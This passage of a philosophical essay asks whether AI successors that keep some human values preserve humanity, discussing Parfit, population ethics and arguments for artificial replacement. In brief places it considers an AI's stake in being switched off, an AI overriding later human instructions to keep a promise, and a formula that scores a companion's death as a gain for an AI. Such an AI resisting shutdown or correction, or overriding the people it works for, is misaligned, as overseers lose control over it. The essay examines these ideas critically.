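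4. People's concern for their own survival is a good model for the moral concern they should have for humanity's.
5. Therefore, successors who carry a strand of human values give humanity some of what matters in survival, and this is a partial success even if no humans remain.

Many philosophers reject the first premise. In an example Parfit adapts from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a surgeon will operate on a conscious prisoner. While the prisoner is in agony, the surgeon will wipe his memories, then give him Napoleon's memories, then Napoleon's character. The prisoner seems to have as much reason as ever to dread the pain, which suggests he expects to feel it however little of his psychology is left. The prisoner is certain that there must be a fact about who feels the pain, and Parfit thinks the Combined Spectrum answers the objection by making that very hard to believe. But the objection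 has little force when applied to humanity as a whole, which feels no pain beyond what its members feel. Something like the first premise could therefore hold for traditions even if the premise is wrong about persons.

Parfit offers some support for the second premise, since he often compares people to nations. Most of us already believe that a nation's existence involves nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory, and that there may be no answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066. He uses this to make his view of persons easier to accept. Arguing from persons to nations is riskier, because a nation has members with lives of their own. If an invader had killed everyone in England but kept up its parliament and its Christmas carols, the survival of those traditions would have done nothing for the people killed. The earlier stages of a person,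 by contrast, aren't separate people who can be murdered. So even if the premise is true, it covers only what happens to humanity as a collective, and each death also counts against the outcome.

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, her reply to Parfit, Christine Korsgaard supposes he is right that she is not, in any deep sense, identical to whoever will occupy her body in the future. She argues that she still has reasons to regard herself as the same rational agent, and that these reasons are practical, not metaphysical. A person has one body and has to decide what to do with it, and most things worth doing take time. Her argument raises a different doubt about humanity, which has much less of this unity of agency because it seldom decides anything as a whole. If Korsgaard is right about persons, a research institute halfway through a 300-year project with its AI colleagues might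 have a better claim to survive through them than humanity at large does.

The third premise leaves out memory, which many people would put first. Parfit's direct links include memories and intentions as well as desires and character, and successors with human values might have only the last two, though they could in principle have more. In one of his examples, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, and she seems to remember lightning striking a church tower in Venice, a city she has never visited. Jane then knows something of what it was like to be Paul that day. Training an AI on people's memoirs is more like the case of a climber who is knocked unconscious and later seems to remember his companion's last shout, but only because the companion has told him about it. A system that has read about Venice may not seem to itself to remember anything, though if it did, Parfit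 would not rule out the link just because its cause was unusual.

Parfit also requires the links to be distinctive. He imagines people who reproduce by dividing, beginning with Eve. Quinquagesima, the fiftieth person down the line, has inherited Eve's ability to speak and swim but nothing that sets Eve apart from others in her community, so Parfit counts the two as no longer connected in the way that matters. By this standard, a value that every successful society has would contribute nothing to humanity's survival through its successors. That seems wrong if we care about the value itself. People who want there to be kindness in a million years don't want it any less on learning that aliens are kind too. What makes a trait *ours* can differ from what makes it worth keeping, and the argument switches between the two.

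The fourth premise is the weakest. A bully's survival matters to the bully without being good for anyone else, and the survival of a cruel humanity could be a disaster. When Parfit links self-concern with morality, he reasons in the opposite direction. He describes a boy who starts to smoke, hardly caring that he may suffer for it in fifty years. Parfit thinks it can be rational to care less about a distant self because the connections are weak, so he criticises the boy on moral grounds. He argues that future selves are like future generations, who have no vote, and that it is wrong to do to them what it would be wrong to do to other people. If this is right, a weak connection to our successors might excuse us from caring whether we survive in them, but not from caring whether they suffer.

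Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, admires the book but strongly disagrees with its case for a more impersonal morality, including the practical lessons it draws from the theory of persons. Without the fourth premise, the argument can still show that a strand would preserve humanity to some degree, but not that this would be a success.

### The Russian's promise

One of Parfit's own examples favours a fixed core. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her, and if he loses them, he wants her to think of him as dead and of her husband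 as his corrupted later self. In middle age he asks for her consent. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe that she is not free to agree, because the man she made the promise to no longer exists.

The middle-aged man has kept most of what the young man was, including his memories of their wedding. The young man nevertheless thinks that he would not survive the loss of his political ideals, so he is not judging survival simply by how many connections remain. A humanity that regarded compassion as essential to itself could likewise think that it had not survived in successors who lacked compassion, even if they had kept the other 95 per cent of its values.

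To apply his method on a larger scale, suppose people had an AI promise to protect compassion even if later generations told it to stop, and 300 years later a harsher generation did. The AI would be in the wife's position. But a person in sound mind can usually release others from promises made to them, whatever the promises say. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The wife can resist this reasoning only by believing that her husband is, in some sense, not the man she promised, and the AI would have to believe the same of everyone alive.

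The story also depends on our liking the young man's ideals. Suppose instead that he is a proud young landowner who makes his wife promise never to let him free his serfs, and that by forty he has come to see serfdom as monstrous. He could have called his pride essential to him just as sincerely, but few readers would want her to keep her promise. A person can treat some values as a condition of survival, but we have to decide on other grounds whether those values deserve that status.

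### Several heirs

In Parfit's operation, each of the two resulting people inherits the original person's whole psychology. AI successors might instead each inherit only some human values. For example, one civilisation might keep compassion, another curiosity and a third the love of music, so that all three values survived but each civilisation had lost two of them.

Parfit describes a division that goes well. A man who longs to be both a novelist and a philosopher splits in two, and each resulting person takes up one career and is glad when the other succeeds. But both keep the rest of his character. A civilisation that inherited only human curiosity would have nothing to stop it from running horrible experiments, and one that inherited only compassion might never learn enough medicine to help anybody.

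Much would depend on whether the heirs stayed in contact. In the 1971 paper, Parfit imagines being able to disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam he divides his mind, works on a different calculation in each half, then reunites it to write up the better result. Civilisations that lived side by side could similarly make up for what the others lacked, with the compassionate one objecting to harmful experiments and using the results of harmless ones. If they settled separate galaxies and lost touch, nobody would have all three values, and a list of the values that had survived would make the outcome look much better than it was in any one place.

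Human values surviving as one strand within a single civilisation is more like fusion, Parfit's term for the opposite of division. In his example, two people grow into one while they sleep, and the person who wakes up can recall both lives. Compatible tastes survive together, while conflicting ones weaken or cancel out. If one person hates red hair and always votes Labour, and the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the result is a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair.

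In a fusion, a value can disappear without anyone rejecting it. If humans wanted to leave wilderness alone and AIs wanted just as much to build on it, a blend of the two might have no feelings about wilderness. Parfit says that only "the very self-satisfied" would regard every such change as death, and he notes that people could choose partners carefully and even try a temporary fusion first. But in the later book he allows that if only two things gave his life meaning, the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner, merging with a Conservative who hated Wagner might be nearly as bad as dying. Whether humanity should fear a blend therefore depends on which of its values would cancel out, which we can't tell from the share that survives.

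### What people count as the same

All of these cases rely on readers' reactions, which psychologists have collected more systematically. In *The Essential Moral Self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider most important to identity. In one, participants read about a man who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. Depending on the version, he loses the ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his conscience, or is unchanged. Participants were most inclined to say that he was no longer himself when he had lost his conscience. Across the five experiments, moral traits mattered most. Memory, especially of one's own life, was also fairly important, while perception mattered about as little as physical features.

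Tobia (2015), in *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect*, found that the direction of a moral change also matters. Gage was an American railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848 and is said to have become a much worse man. Some participants read about a kind man who turned cruel after such an accident, and others read about a cruel man who turned kind. Participants were more inclined to say that the original man no longer existed when he had changed for the worse.

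*Normative Judgments and Individual Essence* (De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, 2017) extended this to nations and other things that aren't people. In the first of four studies, participants were more likely to say a nation was still the same nation if it had become more egalitarian than if it had become more discriminatory. In the second, the effect varied with participants' own moral beliefs. The third and fourth traced it to an assumption that things are good at their core, so that improvement brings out what was already there. When the experimenters changed people's beliefs about a thing's core, judgements about its survival changed too.

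These results support the third premise as a description of what people believe, since participants seem to think that a person's identity depends more on moral character than on memories. They also suggest that people apply similar standards to collectives, but they don't show that these beliefs are correct. Some participants may have meant only that a person's character had changed, as a woman might when she says "he's not the man I married" without doubting that he is legally her husband. The experimenters also didn't ask about a humanity without any humans in it.

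If approving of a change makes people more likely to say that a thing has survived, then their saying so isn't independent evidence that the change was good. If successors abolished meat-eating, vegetarians would probably say that humanity had finally become its true self, and cattle farmers would probably say that it had gone wrong. Both groups would mostly be reporting their existing values. The experiments are more useful as a warning that people who liked their successors' values might feel that humanity had survived in them when very little of it had.

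### Weighing selves who disagree

A person who expects her values to change has to decide which values should guide her choices. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses the example of Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and as a conservation officer and expects either job to gradually change what she values. Pettigrew proposes that she combine the values of her past, present and future selves in a weighted average and choose the option that scores best on it.

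Suppose Aneri now rates a life in the police at 4 out of 10 and a life in conservation at 7. If she joined the police, she would come to rate that life at 10, whereas if she went into conservation, she would still rate that life at 7. Conservation therefore scores 7 however her present and future selves are weighted. The police career also scores 7 if the two selves get equal weight, but it scores 8.8 if her future self gets a weight of 0.8, and 5.2 if her future self gets 0.2. The calculation also assumes that different selves' ratings share a common scale, an assumption Pettigrew has to defend at length.

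He allows that some selves may have more weight than others. One natural guide is Parfit's connectedness, which would give more weight to a future self who shares more of Aneri's present psychology. He also thinks past selves can earn some weight through the sacrifices they made for the present one. For example, a woman who has lost interest in the piano might owe something to her younger self, who practised for ten years.

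Weighting by connectedness would prevent people from making almost any future score well by building successors who were delighted with it. Without this weighting, a civilisation of contented paperclip makers would rate its own world at 10 and outvote the humans who rated it at 0. If weight depends on shared values, the paperclip makers' rating counts for nothing, but so does their pain. That may be tolerable in a theory about how to plan one's own life, but most people would think it wrong to ignore the agony of beings who did not share their values. The idea about sacrifice is more promising. Successors who owed their existence to human work would have a reason to give human values some weight even if they no longer held them, although the theory doesn't ensure that they would act on it.

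### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, applies Parfit's idea directly to humans and AIs. (*Eigen* is German for "own".) An agent's identity is a pattern of information that other beings can carry to different degrees, and the agent should judge an outcome by

S = Σ c(i) × w(i),

where w(i) is the wellbeing of each being i and c(i) is how connected that being is to the agent's pattern, from 0 to 1. An egoist sets c at 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian sets it at 1 for every sentient creature. Hendrycks thinks that the right values lie in between and that an AI that saw itself this way would have less reason to resist being switched off, since much of what it cared about would continue elsewhere.

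To measure connectedness, Hendrycks pictures an identity as a mosaic of tiles, such as memories and traits. Beings that carry the same tile split the credit for it. If a pattern has ten equally informative tiles and a single successor carries eight of them, that successor's connectedness is 0.8. If a second successor carries the same eight, each scores 0.4. He compares deleting spare copies of an AI to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which loses nothing of the play. But deleting a copy does destroy something once the copies have built up separate histories.

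The theory also distinguishes growth from replacement. An update that gives an AI new skills while keeping its character and memories is growth, but one that overwrites them destroys the AI and replaces it. Hendrycks applies the same distinction to communities, which have their own patterns of law, memory and trust. He argues that a mayor of Chicago who sold the city's parks to power a machine capable of colossal bliss would betray the community, because the machine has no connection to it. He thinks new minds should join a community gradually, with roles and relationships of their own, and he would deny AIs significant autonomy until they had done so.

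Mutual information, the quantity behind the mosaic, is in some ways an odd measure of whether human values have survived. It is how much you can learn about one thing from another. You could learn a great deal about humans from a successor that hated precisely what humans love, or from one that kept only a record of human values. Hendrycks leaves open whether to count all information or only psychological contents. Counting only psychological contents might exclude the mere record, but it wouldn't obviously exclude the successor with reversed values.

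Splitting the credit also departs from Parfit, who held that a second heir takes nothing away from the first. Under the mosaic formula, each tile contributes its share of the pattern multiplied by the *average* wellbeing of the beings that carry it. Hendrycks can therefore say that creating huge numbers of generic, barely contented AIs would make things worse by the community's standards. But the formula would also give one blissful machine carrying every human trait the same score as a billion equally happy people carrying the same traits.

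The averaging causes more trouble for his main practical proposal. Hendrycks wants AIs to build up private histories with particular people, so that an AI would protect its human companion as part of itself. He thinks a model that serves hundreds of millions of users in the same way is a stranger to all of them and would lose nothing of itself by destroying one. But suppose an AI with a wellbeing of 10 shares half its pattern with a woman whose wellbeing is 6, and nobody else carries any of it. The shared half counts at their average wellbeing and contributes 0.5 × 8 = 4, and the rest contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the total is 9. If she dies and the AI's own wellbeing stays the same, it keeps all the memories, her lower wellbeing drops out of the average, and the total rises to 10. An AI that grieved for her, or needed her to carry the pattern into the future, might still want her alive. Hendrycks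 calls his formulas a starting point and thinks better measures of connectedness may exist, but a better measure would have to count her as more than a second copy of what the AI already remembers.

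## How population ethics judges successors with other values

We can judge whether successors have good lives without assuming they share our values, just as a farmer can tell that a cow has a good life without assuming the cow has any opinion about good lives. Someone who values happiness can call a future full of happy successors good even if those successors care only about prime numbers. Successors could also agree with us about everything and still be wretched, for example if they longed for friends but lived alone around distant stars.

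Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares futures containing different people, or different numbers of them. Its theories mostly rank futures by how good the lives in them are, and much less often by what the people living those lives believe. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, counts every being with moral status, human or not, towards the value of a future. On that approach, successors' lives would matter even if the successors had kept no human values.

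### Two futures compared

Suppose that welfare is measured on a scale where 100 is a superb life and lives stop being worth living at 0. In one future, ten billion humans each have a welfare of 80. In the other, ten trillion successors each have a welfare of 10. The only human value they have kept is a liking for pleasure, and they get a mild, steady supply of it. They don't suffer, but they have no friends, art or curiosity.

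| View | Ten billion humans at 80 | Ten trillion successors at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 800 billion | 100 trillion |
| Critical-level view, with the level at 20 | 600 billion | minus 100 trillion |
| Person-affecting view | depends on who exists anyway | depends on who exists anyway |

On the total view, a future's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. Each successor has an eighth of a human's welfare, but there are a thousand times as many successors as humans, so their future is worth 125 times as much as the human one. Value is again linear, but in the number of lives rather than in resources.

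On the critical-level view, we subtract a fixed level from each person's welfare before adding, so a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above that level. If each successor has a welfare of 10 and the critical level is 20, each counts as minus 10. Their future is then worse than a universe with nobody in it, although each of them has a life worth living.

This result depends heavily on the level. Below about 9.93, the successors' future is better than the humans'. Between there and 10, it has positive value but less than the humans' future, and above 10 its value is negative. Nobody could claim to know the right level that precisely. At a level of 20, a billion people in torment, each with a welfare of minus 80, would count as minus 100 billion, which is only a thousandth as bad as the ten trillion mildly contented successors. The view therefore implies that creating the tormented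 people would be the better choice, which most people would find very hard to believe.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Suppose people choose between the two futures today, and everyone now alive will have the same life whichever they choose. Whether the future humans or the successors ever exist then depends on the choice, so neither future is worse for anybody. If building the successors used up living people's pensions, choosing that future would be worse, because the pensioners already exist and the successors' pleasure wouldn't count in favour of creating them.

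If the successors already exist and the choice is whether to switch them off to make room for new humans, the successors' welfare counts and that of the possible humans doesn't. A company could therefore get an answer that favours its machines by building them before anyone asks the question.

Successors could also matter on this view because of what they do for people alive now. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful by giving us a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after our deaths. But successors who only enjoyed mild pleasure would probably benefit us much less in this way than successors who carried on some of our projects.

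The strict person-affecting view is hard to accept because it implies that creating ten trillion beings in agony would not be bad, since it would not be worse for anyone who would exist anyway. Many of its defenders therefore add that creating miserable lives is bad, even though creating happy ones isn't good. This lets them condemn a future of suffering successors but still gives them no reason to want a future of flourishing ones.

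### Where the welfare numbers come from

We assumed the successors' welfare of 10. To justify that number, we need a theory of wellbeing, an account of what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Hedonists say that only pleasure and pain matter. Desire theorists say that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. On objective theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

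The successors in the example want only mild pleasure, and they always get it. The scores below are invented to illustrate how far the theories can differ. Humans score 80 under all three theories.

| Theory of wellbeing | Welfare of each successor | Their future on the total view | Their future with a critical level of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 10 | 125 times as good as the humans' | worse than nothing |
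| Satisfied desires | 90 | 1,125 times as good | about 1,170 times as good |
| Objective goods | 1 | 12.5 times as good | worse than nothing |

The successors' lives are identical in every row, but switching from hedonism to desire satisfaction changes the rating of their future from worse than nothing to more than a thousand times better than the humans' future. Counting only well-informed desires wouldn't change this, because more information wouldn't make these successors want friends or art. They no longer have the values that would make those things attractive.

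How the loss of human values affects successors' welfare depends on the theory of welfare. On an objective theory, it lowers their welfare because they miss out on things like friendship. On hedonism, it makes no difference unless it changes how they feel. On the desire theory, it can make them better off, since beings who want less are easier to satisfy.

People usually choose between these theories by consulting their own reactions to cases like this one. So a judge who ignores whether successors hold human values still relies on human values to measure how well the successors are doing. Successors who judged humans by their own values might think that humans wasted time on friendships when they could have pursued pleasure.

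A similar problem arises over which beings count at all. As Mogensen explains, many philosophers think a being has moral status if and only if it can have good or bad experiences. Others think consciousness without such feelings may be enough, or that a being with preferences could matter even if it had no experiences. If preferences are enough, ten trillion successors that had preferences but no experiences could outweigh humanity. Digital minds could conceivably reach such numbers, since copying them may be easy and inexpensive.

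### Shiller's argument for artificial replacement

Derek Shiller thinks considerations about welfare give us a strong reason to replace ourselves. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, takes two things for granted. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love. It will also be fairly easy to leave out human vices, such as cruelty and arbitrary prejudice. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

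1. If we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
2. Human lives are far from the best possible. Artificial creatures could have much better ones and would use resources more efficiently.
3. Humans could die out gradually without much cost to people alive at the time.
4. We should therefore bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to artificial creatures.

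Shiller supports the first premise with the example of global warming. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate, even though our choices will affect who is born, so the victims will owe their existence to what we did. He argues that it makes little sense to accept a duty not to make future people worse off but reject a duty to make them better off when different people will exist in each case, because we can only choose between a future with more wellbeing and one with less. He adds that nearly every major policy does some harm in the far future, so if we counted the harms and ignored the benefits, we could hardly do anything.

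Shiller proposes replacing humanity without killing or coercing anyone. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He doesn't want to stop anyone from having children, and he allows that it may not be wrong to refuse. He claims only that replacement is "the good and decent thing" for our species to do.

These concessions make the argument gentler but put the third premise in doubt. People who don't want children would lose little, but for many others, having no children or grandchildren would be one of the worst things that could happen. If they remain free to have families, humanity probably won't die out. Suppose only 1 per cent of ten billion people keep having children, their descendants also want large families, and their numbers double every generation. After seven generations there would be almost 13 billion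 of them. Extinction would require either that nearly everyone in each generation agree not to have children, or the coercion that Shiller rules out.

Shiller anticipates other objections. He says that if a good life needs some struggle and failure, we could build that into artificial creatures, and could even give them gambling problems or make them neurotic about love. He thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if human lives contained exactly the right amount of misery. He doubts that medicine could perfect humans as easily as engineers could start from scratch, and says even perfected humans would need a lot of food and land. He tells those who value diversity that artificial creatures could vary much more than humans do, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

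His assumption that we could leave out our vices is more troublesome. It requires people to control what their successors value, and they may fail. The argument does not support replacing humans with whatever AI they happen to end up with.

Shiller imagines successors who are "deeply caring, loyal, respectful, wise, good-humored" and emotionally stable. These are human ideals, and he hopes for beings who live up to them better than we do. His argument therefore favours successors who have kept much of what people value. It would support the ten trillion pleasure-seekers only if hedonism is true and large numbers can make up for low welfare.

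By the same argument, the successors should step aside once they could design beings with still better lives, and so should those beings in turn. Shiller might welcome this, but his view implies that no civilisation would have much reason to want its own way of life to continue.

He suggests three ways for sceptics to resist his conclusion. They could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. They could argue that something about humans is irreplaceable, although he thinks choosing naturalness would be arbitrary. They could also deny that we owe future generations much, which he considers an extreme position. He accepts that some readers may treat his conclusion as proof that one of the assumptions is wrong.

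### Successors as an insurance policy

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, make a more modest proposal. They think human extinction would be a terrible loss that people should try to prevent. But if irreversible climate change or an incurable virus were slowly making the Earth uninhabitable, people could build humanoid robots to carry on part of humanity's value.

Some of the robots would imitate particular people. Lavazza and Vilaça take this idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to behave exactly like her seriously ill daughter. Other robots would combine average human psychology with a selection of desirable traits. The robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are, so Lavazza and Vilaça accept that much of what is valuable about humans would be lost.

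They think some of it would survive even so. Unconscious robots could keep doing science. They could also treat one another well, as Klara does when she gives up a part she needs in the hope of saving Josie. They might recreate life from chemicals, or guide the evolution of simple organisms until beings like us existed again.

In a published commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) asks how much a world of unconscious robots would be worth. He points out that people could survive as such robots if psychological continuity is enough for survival and if memories and desires don't have to involve experience. A person could then outlive humanity without ever feeling anything again, and on any theory of wellbeing except hedonism, this might be good for them.

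Erler imagines that you are offered many extra years of life, but would spend them like a sleepwalker, completely unaware of what you were doing. You might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge, play the piano brilliantly or finish your novel, but nobody would ever consciously read it. He thinks few of us would accept the offer. He also describes a world of programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, which make endless progress in science and culture with nobody conscious of it, and questions whether that world would contain much of value.

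His examples are persuasive about knowledge and skill, which seem rather pointless if nobody enjoys or uses them. But the objection doesn't refute the hope of recreating conscious life, because that hope depends on what the robots might bring about. Even a hedonist who thought the robots themselves were worthless could value a 1 per cent chance that they would one day restore a civilisation as good as ours.

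The more serious difficulty may be the cost. Erler suggests spending the money on preventing extinction instead. Suppose there is a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and the robots have a 1 per cent chance of restoring civilisation afterwards. Building them would raise the chance of a good future by only a tenth of a percentage point. If the same money could reduce the risk of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent, prevention would achieve ten times as much. Robots might still be worth buying once the best preventive measures were fully funded.

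Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a rogue AI that destroyed humanity might itself be a kind of "super-successor", since humans created and educated it. Erler finds this unlikely, because a rogue AI would probably be an unconscious system pursuing a distorted goal, much like the one that made molecular smileys. Such a system would be descended from us but have none of the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want to save.

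People would also have to decide which traits and which individuals to copy. They might exclude criminals, but a world of only heroes, or only kind and submissive Klaras, might not work very well. Because people disagree so deeply, Lavazza and Vilaça want a machine-learning algorithm to choose the traits that best express the value of life on Earth. An algorithm might well find a mixture of personalities that could live together, but it can't discover what is valuable by examining neutral data. It will favour non-violence if its trainers reward that, so they would still be making most of the moral decisions.

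Lavazza and Vilaça reply to Erler that the successors would be worth creating to preserve "remnants of human values", but not to hasten our extinction. They explain to another commentator, Walter Glannon, that people would train an AI to have typically human dispositions and as much knowledge as possible, rather than upload minds. Unlike Shiller's successors, which have to be better than humans, these remnants only have to be better than nothing.

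### Muzak and potatoes

The total view has a notorious implication that closely resembles a future in which only a strand of human values survives. However good the lives of ten billion people are, the total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. In the same way, a vast heap of bottles could contain more milk than one full bottle, even if each held only a drop. Parfit calls this implication the Repugnant Conclusion in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004, first published in 1986). He imagines that the people in the larger population never suffer, but have only muzak (bland background music) and potatoes.

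Saying that quality matters more than quantity isn't enough to solve the problem. Suppose ten billion humans live at a welfare of 80, and ten billion successors live at 40 in a galaxy the humans will never reach. It is hard to believe things would be better if the successors had never existed, since their lives are well worth living and they harm nobody. Now suppose some natural change brings everyone to 65. The humans lose 15 each, while the successors, who were worse off, gain 25 each. This seems an improvement. But if both judgments are right, twenty billion beings at 65 can't be worse than ten billion humans at 80, which many people would have denied at the start.

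Parfit's original version is about people on either side of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it. He also gives a longer argument in which every step looks like a definite improvement but the last leaves an enormous population living on muzak and potatoes. Someone who set a critical level of 50 could reject the first step, but would have to say that the distant successors' existence was bad in itself.

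Parfit looks for an answer by first considering a single life. He imagines choosing between another hundred years of extremely high quality, which he calls the Century of Ecstasy, and living forever on muzak and potatoes, which he calls the Drab Eternity. Each day of the Drab Eternity would be worth living, so its total value would eventually exceed any finite amount. He would still choose the century, because he thinks no amount of life on muzak and potatoes could be as good for him.

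He then suggests applying a similar idea to the whole world. According to what he calls perfectionism, a change can be for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, even if it greatly benefits the people it affects. In his longer argument, the world might lose Mozart's music in the first step and Haydn's in the second, followed by Venice and Verona. Near the end, the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*. Nobody could reasonably choose to save that performance over helping people who were badly off, so a perfectionist has to object to the first step, the loss of Mozart's music.

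The ten trillion successors who kept only a liking for pleasure are in much the same position as the people with muzak and potatoes. The main difference is that those people might long for Mozart, while the successors would be perfectly satisfied. A desire theorist would therefore judge the successors' future much better than the other, but a perfectionist would see little difference between them, because the world has lost Mozart whether or not anybody misses him.

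Parfit also imagines a less depressing version, in which the best things survive but are spread very thinly. Everyone has one superb experience in a lifetime, and the rest is muzak and potatoes. He finds this less repugnant, but still finds it hard to believe that it would be better than ten billion excellent lives. Whether the best things survive among AI successors depends on which human values they keep. If one in every thousand of the ten trillion successors had the full set of human values and the means to live by them, there would be ten billion of these beings, as many as in the human future, and Mozart would still have an audience. He would have none if all ten trillion had kept only the liking for pleasure. A perfectionist should therefore prefer a future in which a small share of successors have all the human values to one in which a vast population has kept just one.

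Perfectionism doesn't require the best things to be human. Successors who had lost all interest in music might create far better mathematics than ours, or have deeper friendships than any human has had. If Parfit's list of the best things is right, their future could be better than ours by perfectionist standards, however few human values survived. Much would depend on whether human judges could recognise what was good about it.

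Parfit wrote that perfectionism seemed to him "at times, crazy". We can arrange music in a fairly smooth series from Mozart to muzak, with each step only slightly worse than the last. It is hard to explain why any amount of music at one point should be worth less than a little at the point before. Perfectionists also have to say how the best things compare with great suffering. Parfit rejected the view that preserving the best things always matters more than preventing such suffering, so the survival of Mozart's music would not make a future with a great many torture chambers a success.

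Parfit (2016) later tried another approach. He accepts that every life worth living adds value, and that this value never diminishes, but holds that many people with a high quality of life can be better than any number of people whose lives are much less good. The ten billion humans would then be better than the ten trillion successors, and adding more successors would never change that. This preserves the common intuition, but this view, too, needs an explanation of where high-quality lives begin on a smooth scale.

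Others would accept the Repugnant Conclusion. *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* points out that some versions of it don't seem repugnant. Much depends on what the successors' lives are like. A successor might have a welfare of 10 because it exists for a single delightful afternoon, or because it spends a thousand years mildly amused. Ten trillion of the short lives seem much less dismal than ten trillion of the long ones, even if the total welfare is the same.

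### Humanity as valuable in itself

Most of these comparisons treat humanity as a source of good lives or great achievements. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake (it has final value) and that the right response is to try to sustain it. If so, better lives elsewhere needn't make up for the loss of humanity, which would be one way to resist Shiller's argument.

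Numbers matter much less on this view. As Elizabeth Finneron-Burns explains in *‘Humanity’*, Frick thinks that we can cherish and protect something without wanting more instances of it. Being a thousand times as numerous as humans would then not count in the successors' favour. Finneron-Burns objects that humans die, so humanity is like a forest, which survives only if new trees keep growing. Frick can accept this, but he then needs to say how many people are enough, and a few thousand might do.

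Whether partly human successors could sustain what Frick values depends on what makes humanity valuable. He mentions language and rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the ability to create and appreciate art, music and science, and a sense of history. Successors who had all of these but lacked, say, the human interest in sport or romance might preserve much of that value. The pleasure-seekers would lack almost all of these traits.

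Frick also wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state and to remember its past. He imagines each generation of humans starting from scratch, knowing nothing of earlier ones, and thinks that much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. By that standard, successors who valued human history and continued its projects might preserve more of humanity than a tribe of humans who had forgotten that history. But admirable capacities alone can't explain why *humanity* should survive. If aliens had all the same capacities, their survival wouldn't console most people for the loss of humans. Someone who values humanity as a particular thing, as people value the original Sphinx over a good copy, may reject even successors who have everything on Frick's list.

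Finneron-Burns takes the second approach. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and tests the definition on cases where humans survive but humanity arguably doesn't. In one, a catastrophe leaves a single man and woman who can never rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life. She thinks humanity has ended in all three, and that it would also end if AIs or uploaded minds replaced us, even if they could do everything we can.

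Successors would therefore fail her test even if they inherited every human value, because they wouldn't have human bodies. A small share of the future could pass if it belonged to real humans who were free, cultured and flourishing. To explain why bodies matter, she uses Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. It may not matter from the cosmic point of view which species writes symphonies, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

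This is a reasonable account of what many people mean by humanity, but it doesn't support the much stronger conclusion Finneron-Burns draws from it, that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. We can agree that humanity would be over and still think a galaxy of kind, happy uploads who remembered us would be far better than a lifeless one.

In an earlier paper, *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considered when causing extinction would be wrong as a contractualist, for whom an act is wrong if people it affects could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She argued that possible people who never come to exist have no complaint, so causing extinction is wrong only because of what it does to people who do exist, such as pain, early death or psychological trauma. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness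 of Human Extinction*, object to the idea, which they also find in Frick, that possible people have no claim to be brought into existence.

If Finneron-Burns is right, the kind of replacement Shiller describes might wrong nobody, provided everyone agreed to it and nobody suffered, though it could still end something precious. But successors who took over by force would wrong the people they killed or displaced, however many human values they had kept and however good their own lives were.

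## Attachment to human values because they are ours

People could want human values to survive because they are ours, without claiming that they are better than whatever AI successors might come to value. Parents keep a child's clumsy drawing in the same spirit, without thinking it is the best they could have found. Someone attached to human values in this way could agree with Derek Shiller that artificial minds would have better lives than ours and still not want them to replace us.

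### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with a case in which Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use its unique material to make an *Eve* that everyone agrees would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David*, and anyone happy to make the swap cares about the statue's beauty but not about the statue itself.

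The bias toward existing things has limits. According to Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, we should replace an existing thing of value x with something of value y only if y − x > Δ(x), where Δ(x) is the extra weight the existing thing gets because it exists. Suppose human culture is worth 60 and has an extra weight of 20. A successor culture worth 75 would not justify replacing it, but one worth 85 would. Cohen thought we should mourn what we lost even when replacement is justified. He also held that justice always overrides the bias, so nobody could use it to defend a caste system.

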